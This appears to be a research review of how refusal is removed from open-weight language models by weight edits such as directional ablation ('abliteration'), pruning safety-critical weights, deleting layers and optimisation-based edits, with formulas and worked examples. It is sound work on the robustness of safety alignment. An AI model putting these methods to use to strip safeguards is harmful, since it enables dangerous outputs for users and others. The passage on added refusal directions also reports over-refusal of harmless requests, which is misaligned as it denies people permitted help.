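# Removing refusal by editing some of a language model's layers, and what this shows about the depth of safety alignment

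## What is safety alignment, and what is a layer?

Safety alignment is the training that makes a language model decline harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. Developers apply it late, after the model has learned to produce fluent text. Its most visible result is refusal, as when a user asks for help with a crime and the model replies that it cannot assist. Most experiments on safety alignment measure only refusals, because they are easy to count. Researchers have found that small changes to a finished model, sometimes to only some of its layers, can end most of its refusals. Interpreting this finding requires understanding how a model comes to refuse and what a layer does.

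### From predicting text to refusing

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. According to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), modern models process trillions of tokens this way over hundreds of days.

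The result is a base model, which only continues text. If someone types in a quiz question, the model may produce another quiz question instead of an answer because, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, a quiz question in the training text is usually followed by more of them. The model also continues a dangerous request with whatever text would plausibly come next, which may or may not be a helpful reply.

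Post-training is everything that developers do afterwards to turn this predictor into an assistant. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a three-stage recipe of supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each stage can teach the model to refuse requests.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model example requests together with good responses and trains it to reproduce the responses. For safety, developers include harmful requests whose "good response" is a refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the quantity that such training makes as small as possible:

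$$L = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x^h_i, y^r_i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(x^b_j, y^a_j)$$

The first sum runs over harmful requests $x^h$ with refusals $y^r$, and the second over harmless requests $x^b$ with ordinary answers $y^a$. The loss $\ell$ is large when the model assigns the desired response a low probability. A higher $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1, puts more weight on safety but may make the model less useful, since it can also learn to refuse requests that only look dangerous (over-refusal).

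Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the first model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the second model and trains directly on preferred and rejected answers (*Large Language Models*, 2026). For a harmful request, the preferred answer is a refusal, and its wording matters. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes refusals written by people that had low probability under the model being trained. Training towards those refusals inflated the refusal rate and made the model lose earlier skills, while training towards refusals that the model had generated itself did neither.

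Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human judgement with a program that checks each attempt, for instance by comparing a maths answer with the known result. Developers use it mostly for reasoning and coding, but *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* includes it among methods of safety training, with a rule that scores each reply. The paper's training objective also penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, to limit how much training changes it.

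Alignment uses much less data than pretraining. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) trained refusal into three base models of eight or nine billion parameters, using 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset. The Index SLM developers built more than 100,000 preference pairs, which covered writing and instruction following as well as safety. A few thousand safety examples after trillions of tokens of pretraining may change a model only superficially, but we can't tell from the size of a dataset how far its effects reach inside the model.

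### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers. The weights in these layers stay fixed once training ends, while the vectors, which researchers call activations, change with the prompt.

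Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron; "feed-forward part" means the same thing). The usual way of describing how they fit together comes from researchers at Anthropic, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every token has a running vector, the residual stream. The attention part takes in the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The MLP part then does likewise. If $x_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

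$$x'_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad x_\ell = x'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(x'_\ell)$$

At any point, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into a probability for each possible next token.

Attention moves information between tokens, so it can copy something about the word "explosive" into the vector of a later word. The MLP processes each token's vector separately, and researchers often treat it as the place where more abstract processing happens (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026). Because attention only carries information forward from earlier tokens to later ones, only the last token of a prompt can draw on the entire request. That makes it a natural place to look for signs of refusal, which is why Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin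 (2026) measured activations there in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*.

Each layer only adds to the stream, so what it writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. They also pointed out that the stream connects every pair of layers, however far apart, and compared it to a communication channel. An edit that blocks what one layer writes leaves the other layers' contributions in place. But what that layer writes may influence dozens of later layers, so the edit can affect those layers too.

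Post-training changes these activations. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared a Llama model from Meta and a Gemma model from Google with their base versions. In the chat versions, harmful and harmless prompts produced almost completely separate groups of activations, from layer 12 onwards in Llama and at layer 18 in Gemma. The base versions showed no separation like this at any layer. Most edits that remove refusal target the average difference between the two groups, which researchers call the refusal direction.

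### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

In a dense model, every token passes through all the weights of every layer. A mixture-of-experts model splits the MLP part of a layer into many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The model therefore costs much less to run than a dense model of the same size. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Some designs also have shared experts, which process every token.

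"Editing a layer" can therefore mean different things in dense and mixture-of-experts models. A layer of a dense model adds to the residual stream through two weight matrices, one at the end of the attention part and one at the end of the MLP part. A mixture-of-experts layer has the attention matrix plus one matrix for each expert, which can total hundreds. Researchers may report editing such a layer when they changed only its attention matrix. So two studies that each edited a third of a model's layers may have changed very different shares of the weights that write to the stream.

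### What open weights allow

When a company runs its model on its own servers, users can send it text and receive text back. Anyone can download and change the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Editing refusal requires only these weights. Barolo distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source models such as OLMo 2, whose makers also publish the training data and code.

A user who has a model's weights can train it further on new examples, read its activations at every layer, change them while it runs, or rewrite its weight matrices. Rewriting the matrices is permanent and produces a new model file that anyone can run normally and share. People can also use this access to make a model refuse more. In *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), researchers scaled up the weights of components they had linked to detecting and refusing harmful requests, and saved the result as a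 permanent edit.

The developer of a hosted model can watch how people use it and can patch or withdraw it. Once someone downloads an open-weight model, its developer can't recall that copy. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that the companies releasing these models have no idea how people use them, and that removing the safeguards once took time and deep expertise but has recently become far easier. At least one US startup now markets an open-weight model stripped of most of its refusals, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026). Contributors to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, propose that developers test how well a model resists the removal of its safeguards before they release it.

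### How researchers count refusals

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. To measure it, a person or a program has to judge whether each reply is a refusal.

The quickest method is to search replies for stock phrases. Hadetskyi and colleagues used 31 patterns for phrases such as "I cannot". They first deleted any written-out reasoning, because it can discuss refusing even when the final reply complies. Phrase matching misses refusals in unusual words, and it can count a reply as a refusal when it opens with an apology but then gives the instructions. A second language model used as a judge classifies such replies more accurately, though it also makes errors. Human rating is slow, so researchers mostly use it to check the other methods on a sample of replies.

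The number of refusals counted depends on the scoring method. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) scored the same replies with a judge model and with a rule about opening phrases. The judge score counted only actual refusals, whereas the rule also counted unfinished replies. Edits can damage a model so that it rambles or breaks off, and a rule like this one would then record false refusals.

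Some studies measure whether the model complied instead of whether it refused. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether each reply contained the harmful content that the prompt requested. After the activations at Llama's final layer were altered, almost all the replies were empty. An empty reply is neither compliance nor refusal, so a fall in one rate does not guarantee an equal rise in the other. The test used only 32 harmful prompts, so each reply changes the score by about three percentage points.

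How often a model refuses also depends on the requests. Before any edit, Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, refused every chemical and biological request in one of the test sets that Hadetskyi and colleagues used, but only half of the copyright requests. It refused 88% of the cybercrime requests in that set and 100% of the cybersecurity requests in another. Disguising harmful requests makes an even larger difference. The unedited Llama 3 model in *From Detection to Refusal* responded safely to 100% of plainly worded harmful prompts, but to only 72% and 14% under two automated attack methods, respectively.

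*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, concludes that models are difficult to compare because organisations differ so much in their protocols, judges and permitted numbers of attempts. Comparing one model before and after an edit, using the same test set and scoring method, is much more reliable than ranking models using results from several papers.

### Three things that "deep" can mean

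People who call alignment shallow or deep often have different properties in mind.

One meaning of depth is how widely refusal is spread over the layers. Refusal is deep in this sense if it depends on contributions from most of a model's layers, and shallow if a handful of layers produce it. Hadetskyi and colleagues, who edited 24 open-weight models, concluded that refusal is distributed widely across layers, especially in trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts models. An obvious measure of this depth is the edited share, the fraction of a model's layers that an edit changes. The larger the share needed to end refusal, the deeper the alignment would seem to be.

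Depth can also refer to position in the answer. A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If safety training mainly affects the opening tokens, a reply that starts by complying may continue to comply. In 2025, Qi and colleagues called current alignment "shallow" for this reason. Their claim is about positions in the generated text, so it could hold whether few or many layers are involved.

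Safety alignment also varies in durability, meaning how hard it is to undo refusal by changing the model further. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data can undo refusal, and training with no harmful purpose can partly undo it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) varied the last stretch of models' pretraining, then gave them all the same post-training. Preference training removed some of the refusal that the models had learned from supervised examples. Models whose pretraining had ended on safety data lost less of it than those whose pretraining had ended on web data, even though they had not consistently refused more often beforehand. Models with similar refusal rates can evidently differ in how durable their refusal is.

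These properties don't have to occur together. A model might involve every layer in refusing and still comply if its answer starts with a few compliant words. Another might keep refusing throughout a long answer but stop refusing after an hour of fine-tuning.

The number of layers that must be edited to remove refusal does not establish how deep alignment is. If editing a few layers is enough, alignment may be shallow, or the edit may have cut off a signal in the residual stream that many other layers depend on. A model that keeps refusing until most of its layers have been edited might have refusal built into much of its processing, or it might just carry several copies of the same simple signal.

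## How can a weight edit stop a model from refusing?

Most edits that remove refusal change the weights so that no layer can write along the refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues introduced this use of directional ablation in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). According to their first account, the April 2024 blog post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they had originally wanted to identify the circuit behind refusal, meaning the particular attention heads and neurons that produce it. They could find only its rough outline, so they looked for a single signal in the residual stream instead.

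### Finding the direction

The researchers ran each model on some harmful requests and some harmless ones, and recorded the residual stream near the end of each prompt. The refusal direction at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the two averages:

$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x_\ell(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} x_\ell(p)$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful prompts, $B$ is the set of harmless ones, and $x_\ell(p)$ is the activation that prompt $p$ produces. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual prompts and keeps what differs consistently between the two sets. In the team's plots, a single axis separated harmful from harmless prompts, and after a certain layer this axis coincided with the difference between the averages.

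The formula gives a different vector for each layer. The team tried removing each one, measured how much refusal remained on separate prompts, and kept the most effective vector. They then used that single vector throughout the model.

The name "refusal direction" is partly a convenience. The vector might represent harm, danger, or something people have no word for, and the blog post makes no claim about which. The researchers also did not know how a model computes the direction from a request, or how later layers turn it into a written refusal.

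### Removing it from activations and from weights

Let $r$ be the chosen direction, scaled to length 1, and let $x$ be a token's activation. The dot product $r \cdot x$ measures how far $x$ extends along $r$. Directional ablation subtracts exactly that part:

$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x)$$

The result has no component along $r$, and everything at right angles to $r$ stays as it was.

This example uses invented numbers and two dimensions, although real activations have thousands. The activations average (4, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $r$ = (0.6, 0.8). A new harmful prompt produces $x$ = (5, 5). Then $r \cdot x$ = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and the part of $x$ along $r$ is 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting it leaves $x'$ = (0.8, −0.6).

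Applied to activations, the change lasts only while extra code intercepts the model's calculations. Arditi and colleagues made it permanent by moving the subtraction into the weights. A layer writes to the residual stream through a matrix $W$, which turns some internal vector $h$ into the output $Wh$. They replaced $W$ with

$$W' = W - r\,(r^\top W)$$

so that the output becomes $W'h = Wh - r\,(r \cdot Wh)$. This is the old output without its component along $r$, whatever the prompt. They changed every matrix that writes to the stream, including the embedding matrices that supply each token's starting vector. If none of the outputs has a component along $r$, their sum can't have one either. People who share models edited this way often call the method abliteration.

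In the toy example, suppose that the activation (5, 5) is the sum of three outputs:

| Source of the output | Output | Component along $r$ | Output after the weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 0.6 | (0.64, −0.48) |
| Layer 1 | (1, 3) | 3.0 | (−0.80, 0.60) |
| Layer 2 | (3, 2) | 3.4 | (0.96, −0.72) |
| Sum | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (0.80, −0.60) |

The edited outputs add up to the same vector that the projection gave. If someone edited layer 2 alone, 3.6 of the original 7 would remain in the stream. The model might refuse as before or stop refusing entirely, depending on how later layers respond to a weaker signal. (The table ignores one complication: in a real model, editing layer 1 also changes what layer 2 computes.)

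The edit guarantees a zero component only if it reaches everything that writes to the residual stream. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* points out that this was easy to take for granted in the dense models of 2024. In a mixture-of-experts model, common editing software can miss the experts without reporting an error. Some recent models also carry several parallel residual streams and mix them at every layer. The guarantee still holds if the mixing only multiplies whole streams by numbers and adds them, because if every stream lacks the component, their sum lacks it too.

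### What the original experiments found

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families. They gave each model 100 harmful requests, with and without the direction ablated at every layer and token. They searched the replies for stock refusal phrases and used a classifier to judge whether the content was unsafe. Ablation sharply reduced refusals across the models and led them to produce unsafe answers.

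The team also added the direction while models processed 128 harmless requests, which made the models start refusing them. Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that doing so would be unethical and potentially harmful. Removing the direction blocks refusal and adding it causes refusal, which is much stronger evidence that the direction controls refusal than a correlation would be.

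Other groups have reproduced the effect. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, ablated the difference-of-means direction in seven models, most of them newer than those in the original study. They used a judge model to score how far the replies fulfilled harmful requests. The score rose from 2.9% to 79.7% in Llama 3 8B, but only from 0.4% to 53.1% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The effect also extends to other languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, computed the direction from English prompts and tested the ablated models in 14 languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in all of them. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of harmful requests, ablation raised the rate to 87%.

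Removing any direction might disrupt a model enough to stop it from refusing. Removing random directions would test this, but Arditi and colleagues did not report such a control. They did use random text as a comparison when studying the strings that attackers append to a prompt to make a model comply. The attackers' strings suppressed the refusal direction, while random strings did not.

Later studies added the missing control by testing random directions too. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* reports edits to GLM-5.3-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion parameters. Ablating the refusal direction lowered refusal by 41 to 89 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, while ablating a random direction at right angles to it changed nothing. Wollschläger and colleagues also found refusal directions that did significantly better than a baseline of random vectors.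 The effect therefore depends on which direction an edit removes.

The original team found that the edit barely lowered scores on tests of general knowledge, science and maths, but did lower them on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They noted that some TruthfulQA questions touch on misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. Wollschläger and colleagues saw the same pattern in seven models, where ablation lowered TruthfulQA scores by between 3 and 8 percentage points but lowered no score on the other three tests by more than 2.6. A refusal edit can evidently leave most of a model's abilities intact, though these tests don't measure everything a user might care about.

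The method spread quickly. According to a comment on the blog post, one of the project's supervisors later counted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open-weight models.

### Adding at one layer, removing at every layer

Arditi and colleagues caused refusal by adding the direction at only one layer, the one it came from, but they removed refusal by ablating the direction at every layer. The structure of the residual stream may explain this difference. A vector added at one layer reaches all the later ones. Ablation at one layer removes what earlier layers have written along the direction, but later layers can write the direction again because the stream still holds other information about the request.

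Later papers don't quite agree on this difference. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) states that adding the vector at a single layer is sufficient, and that the removal operation "is applied at all layer activations". Wang and colleagues credit the original study with demonstrating that removal "necessitates ablation across all layers". But the study's experiments always ablated the direction at every layer, so they show that this is enough, not that it's necessary. They also don't show that ablating it at a few middle layers is enough. Later studies, including Hadetskyi and colleagues' comparison of 24 models, examined how many layers an edit needs.

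The original paper reports one result from intervening at a single layer. The team subtracted a fixed amount of the refusal direction instead of projecting it out (ablation), and this also ended refusal. Subtraction can push the component along that direction far below zero, which may make it harder for later layers to restore. It also removes the same amount on every prompt, including harmless ones where the component was already small, and it disturbed the models' predictions on harmless text more than ablation did.

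That result is limited evidence about the edited share, because changing the activations at one layer affects everything the stream has accumulated up to that point, while changing one layer's weights affects only what that layer contributes. In the toy example, projecting the stream after layer 2 removes all 7 units along $r$, whereas editing the weights of layer 2 removes 3.4. A report that refusal disappeared after an intervention at one layer could describe either kind of experiment, but only experiments that edit weights show how many layers' weights must be edited.

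### One direction or several?

Wollschläger and colleagues argue that refusal depends on more than one direction. They used gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment method also used to train models, to search for vectors that met three conditions. Adding the vector had to make the model refuse harmless requests, ablating it had to make the model answer harmful ones, and the ablation had to leave responses to harmless requests almost unchanged. On average, ablating these vectors lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less than ablating the difference of means. Part of the capability loss in the earlier experiments therefore came from an imprecise direction rather than the loss of refusal itself.

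They then searched for whole regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. A cone with $N$ dimensions contains every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

except the zero vector, where the $b_i$ are vectors at right angles to one another. In two dimensions, this is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and larger Qwen models seemed to support more dimensions than smaller ones. But as dimensions increased, more of the sampled directions had little effect.

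Each test in the experiment removed only one direction in the five-dimensional cone, and in many cases that was enough to stop the model from refusing. This suggests that an edit doesn't necessarily have to remove all five dimensions.

The number of directions an edit must remove depends on how the model combines them. If a model refuses only when two signals are both present, removing either one stops refusal, so both count as refusal directions even though the edit needs to remove only one. If either signal can trigger refusal by itself, the edit must remove both. The search for cones looks for directions whose removal is effective on its own, so it tends to find signals of the first kind and could easily miss backup signals of the second.

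Directions can also influence one another through the layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating either the difference-of-means direction or a second refusal direction weakened the other in later layers, even though the two were orthogonal. They therefore defined a stricter condition than orthogonality, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer examined.

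Several directions passed this stricter test and still affected refusal, though each successive direction had a smaller effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these independent directions together produced more harmful answers. The combination beat the single difference-of-means direction only with four or more directions, and the gains diminished after that. This is good evidence that removing several directions can remove more refusal, but it comes from one small model. Ablating several difference-of-means directions from different layers brought no improvement.

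Different kinds of refusal have their own directions too. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 types, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because a request was unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for other types. But steering models along any of the 11 directions gave nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. They attribute this to a core of features that all types share, with further features that shape the style of each refusal. A model can thus have several refusal directions that differ mainly in how they make it refuse. In their ablation experiments, however, some components of refusal remained after they removed a direction.

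Removing more directions doesn't always eliminate the remaining refusals. In GLM-5.3-Flash, some refusals of requests involving violence, sexual content and hate survived every edit the researchers tried, including removing at once up to 12 directions computed specifically for those categories. But *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites work by Piras and colleagues in which removing several directions outperformed removing one. Whether extra directions help seems to depend on the model and on how researchers choose the directions, so it needs testing in each case.

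### Where zero lies

Directional ablation sets an activation's component along $r$ to zero, on the assumption that zero means "no refusal". In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) keep the single direction but object that typical activations are often far from zero, so an activation with no component along $r$ may be unlike any the model normally produces. They instead treat refusal as an affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant.

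The toy example has this problem. The harmless average, (1, 1), has a component of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 along $r$. Setting every activation's component to 0 therefore moves harmful prompts past the harmless average, and shifts harmless prompts as well. The affine edit restores the usual harmless value:

$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x) + r\,(r \cdot x_0)$$

where $x_0$ is the average activation on harmless prompts. The harmful activation (5, 5) now becomes (0.8, −0.6) + 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.64, 0.52), which has the same component along $r$ as the harmless average.

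Marshall and colleagues tested this on ten open-weight models by changing the activations at one layer. The difference was clearest in a version of RWKV, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain ablation made it output meaningless characters, while the affine edit produced coherent answers. In Llama 3 8B, the team could also make the model refuse or comply, almost regardless of whether a prompt was harmful, by choosing how much of the direction to put back. They had less control over some other models. A more elaborate method of erasing information from activations didn't help and often made the results worse, so it is still unclear whether a linear edit can fully erase refusal.

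Plain ablation had already worked in 13 transformers, so the missing constant usually does little harm. The RWKV result is mainly useful for interpreting failed edits. If an edited model writes nonsense, the edit may have used the right direction but moved the activations to an unnatural value along it, so the model's failure to answer is not evidence of how many directions refusal uses.

### Edits that assume no direction

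All the edits so far are direction-based, meaning researchers first estimate one or more directions and then remove or adjust them. Optimisation-based edits skip the estimate. The main example is Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), by the developer of an open-source abliteration tool. As Young describes it, ARA searches for a change to each chosen weight matrix that brings its outputs on harmful prompts closer to its outputs on harmless ones, without changing its outputs on the harmless ones. This objective doesn't require the matrices to share a refusal direction.

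The two kinds of edit also differ in rank, the number of independent directions along which an edit can change a matrix's output. Subtracting $r\,(r^\top W)$ is a rank-one change because it alters the output only along $r$. The direction-based edits in Young's experiments had ranks from one to six, and ARA had a rank of 50. The higher rank lets ARA, in principle, act on refusal signals that take a different form in each matrix, but it could also let ARA fit accidental features of the prompts it uses.

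In a report released with the code, ARA's developer says that directional ablation often fails on recent models and that ARA worked better on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Young's was the first published evaluation of ARA. Young ran ARA once on each model. Across five pairs of older and newer models, ARA had an advantage on the newer models in some families and a disadvantage in another.

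Even a consistent advantage for ARA wouldn't refute the single-direction account. ARA's edits have a higher rank than direction-based edits, a different objective and a different range of possible changes, and Young cautions that comparing the two does not test theories of how models represent refusal. ARA might succeed where directional ablation fails because refusal takes many forms across the layers. Or the model might have a single refusal direction that the difference of means estimated badly, which a more flexible edit would still remove.

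## Which layers carry refusal?

The original version of directional ablation changes every layer at once, so it can't show which layers produce refusal. To find out, researchers change one part of a model at a time. Different studies have located refusal in early layers, in a middle band and in the last fifth of the model, partly because their experiments test different things.

### Necessity and sufficiency

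A necessity test removes a part from a model that refuses. If the model then refuses less, its refusal depended on that part. A sufficiency test inserts a part into a model that doesn't refuse. If the model then refuses, the part is enough to produce refusal, given the rest of that model.

Necessity and sufficiency tests can give different results for the same layer. Suppose layer 8 of a model detects harmful requests and layer 20 turns that signal into a refusal. Removing either layer ends refusal, so both are necessary, but adding only one to a model that lacks both does nothing. Sufficiency tests can therefore miss layers that only work together. Necessity tests, like the search for refusal directions, can miss layers that back each other up. If layer 12 also detected harm and could trigger layer 20, removing layer 8 alone would change nothing.

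Each test can also mislead. Removing part of a model may end refusals only by damaging the model's general abilities. A transplanted part may fail because it receives inputs unlike those it had during training. Researchers can transplant activations as well as weights. They do this to measure transition depth, the shallowest layer at which restoring a clean model's activations brings refusal back in a damaged model.

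Some experiments only measure where activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ, which tests neither property. A difference at a layer shows that information about whether a prompt is harmful is present there, but not that the model uses it to refuse.

### Removing individual weights

The best-known early necessity test is in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), by Wei, Huang and colleagues at Princeton. They searched the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 for weights that matter for refusing but not for much else. These weights are hard to isolate because a model has to understand a request for help with fraud before it can decline it, and many weights are therefore used for both understanding and refusing.

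They gave each weight $W_{ij}$ a score that estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \left| W_{ij} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|$$

They averaged this score over harmful requests paired with refusals, and separately over ordinary instructions paired with answers. They then selected the weights with the highest safety scores, excluding any that also ranked highly for ordinary instructions. Setting the selected weights to zero, less than 3% of all weights, raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before the edit.

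When the team skipped the exclusion step and removed the weights with the highest safety scores, the smaller model also stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 35%. A researcher running a necessity test without checking general ability could easily have mistaken that damage for the removal of refusal.

The team also found that removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks (independent output directions) from the weight matrices, or about 2.5%, greatly increased compliance. One such edit made the model comply with 71% of plainly worded harmful requests while its average accuracy remained at 58%.

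The 3% figure provides almost no evidence about which layers carry refusal, though people often cite it to show that refusal occupies a small region. An edit to 3% of the weights could still change every layer, giving an edited share of 100%. Wei and colleagues ranked weights within each row of each matrix, so before the exclusion step they took the same percentage from every layer. Their method therefore could not have found that refusal sits in a few layers, even if it does.

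One of their comparisons shows that detecting harm is different from causing refusal. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head (one of several units that make up the attention part of a layer). In the smaller model, the classifiers for more than half of the heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of general ability, removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers weakened refusal less than removing the weights chosen by score.

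Later work questioned whether these weights form a stable region at all. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated the search with ten different sets of harmful prompts. They measured how far the ten resulting regions $S_0, \dots, S_9$ overlapped:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}$$

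The overlap is 1 if all ten searches select the same weights and 0 if no weight appears in all ten. For the gradient-based score in Llama 2 7B, it was between 0.29 and 0.42, depending on how many weights the search selected. It fell to between 0.17 and 0.24 after the researchers excluded weights important for ordinary instructions. The overlap also fell for a method that selects whole neurons, from between 0.48 and 0.62 to between 0.14 and 0.19 across four models.

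These overlaps are low but far above chance. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common, so the searches do find a shared core. But much of what each search selects depends on its prompts. The 3% that Wei and colleagues identified is therefore better understood as one set of weights whose removal ends refusal than as the place where refusal is stored.

### Removing whole layers

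Zhao, Li and colleagues at Singapore Management University removed entire layers instead (*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, 2024). They tested 100 harmful prompts on each of four models, deleting runs of consecutive layers, up to half of the total, until the model gave a harmful answer. They then counted how often each layer belonged to a run whose removal produced such an answer.

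The layers with the highest counts were mostly early ones, and almost none of the later layers mattered. The top three in Llama 2 7B were layers 4 to 6 of 32, and the top five in Mistral 7B were layers 2 to 6 of 32. The researchers concluded that early layers are crucial for recognising harmful requests.

The result is weaker evidence about refusal than it seems. Deleting a layer removes everything it does, and later layers depend on early ones for basic information about the text. A model without layers 4 to 6 may answer a harmful request because it no longer fully processes the request's meaning. The search order could also favor early layers. The paper describes starting near the model's input and stopping once an answer becomes harmful. If the search always ran in this order, it would tend to find early layers because it reached them first.

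Zhao and colleagues used their result to build a defence. They retrained the early layers they had found, plus three middle layers, so that the activations of the last few layers pointed towards a refusal when the model received a harmful prompt. This reduced the average success rate of five attack methods to 11.3% in Mistral 7B and to nearly zero in Llama 2 7B. But the three middle layers had contributed little to refusal in the removal experiment, and the researchers included them to involve more of the model. The defence's success therefore doesn't confirm that refusal was originally in the early layers, since training may be able to strengthen refusal through many different layers.

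### A band in the middle

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) is the source of the widely repeated claim that refusal depends on a small group of consecutive middle layers. The researchers located these layers by comparing angles between activations and then scaling weights.

For the angle comparison, they recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of prompts at every layer. Some pairs contained two harmless prompts, and others contained one harmless and one harmful prompt. In the first few layers both kinds of pair were equally similar. Then a gap opened, widened quickly over several layers and levelled off. The layers where it widened gave a rough first estimate of the band. According to Baek's seminar slides on the paper, the gap did not appear in the models' pretrained versions, which suggests that alignment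 created it. (The comparison left out Phi-3, whose developer, Microsoft, has not released a pretrained version.)

The researchers tested whether these layers cause refusal, which a gap between activations doesn't show. They strengthened a candidate band of layers by multiplying its weights by a constant, then counted refusals on 731 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. They chose such questions because small changes in a model's caution affect how many it refuses. They extended the band one layer at a time, treating each added layer as a safety layer if refusals rose and concluding that the band had become too wide if refusals fell.

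Baek lists the final bands as layers 6 to 12 in Llama 3 8B, 6 to 14 in Llama 2 7B, 6 to 11 in Gemma 2B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3 mini. Gemma 2B has 18 layers and the others have 32. Its band therefore extends well past the model's midpoint, while the Llama bands end before their midpoints. The "middle" band in Llama 2 7B shares layer 6 with the "early" layers that Zhao and colleagues found in the same model.

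Scaling the weights of certain layers changes how often a model refuses questions it should answer. This doesn't cleanly test whether those layers are necessary or sufficient for refusal. A layer could affect these mistaken refusals without being needed to refuse a request for a bomb recipe.

Li and colleagues repeated both steps. They found the same three phases in the angle comparison, at nearly the same depths for all ten sets of harmful prompts, but could not reproduce the exact boundaries. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so they used GPT-4 as a judge, which agreed closely with a human rater. On other sets of harmless questions, strengthening a progressively wider band of layers in Llama 2 7B produced several peaks in refusals instead of one. Across the question sets, the peaks occurred when the band ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29. In Llama 3 8B, they occurred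 at layers 13, 16 and 28.

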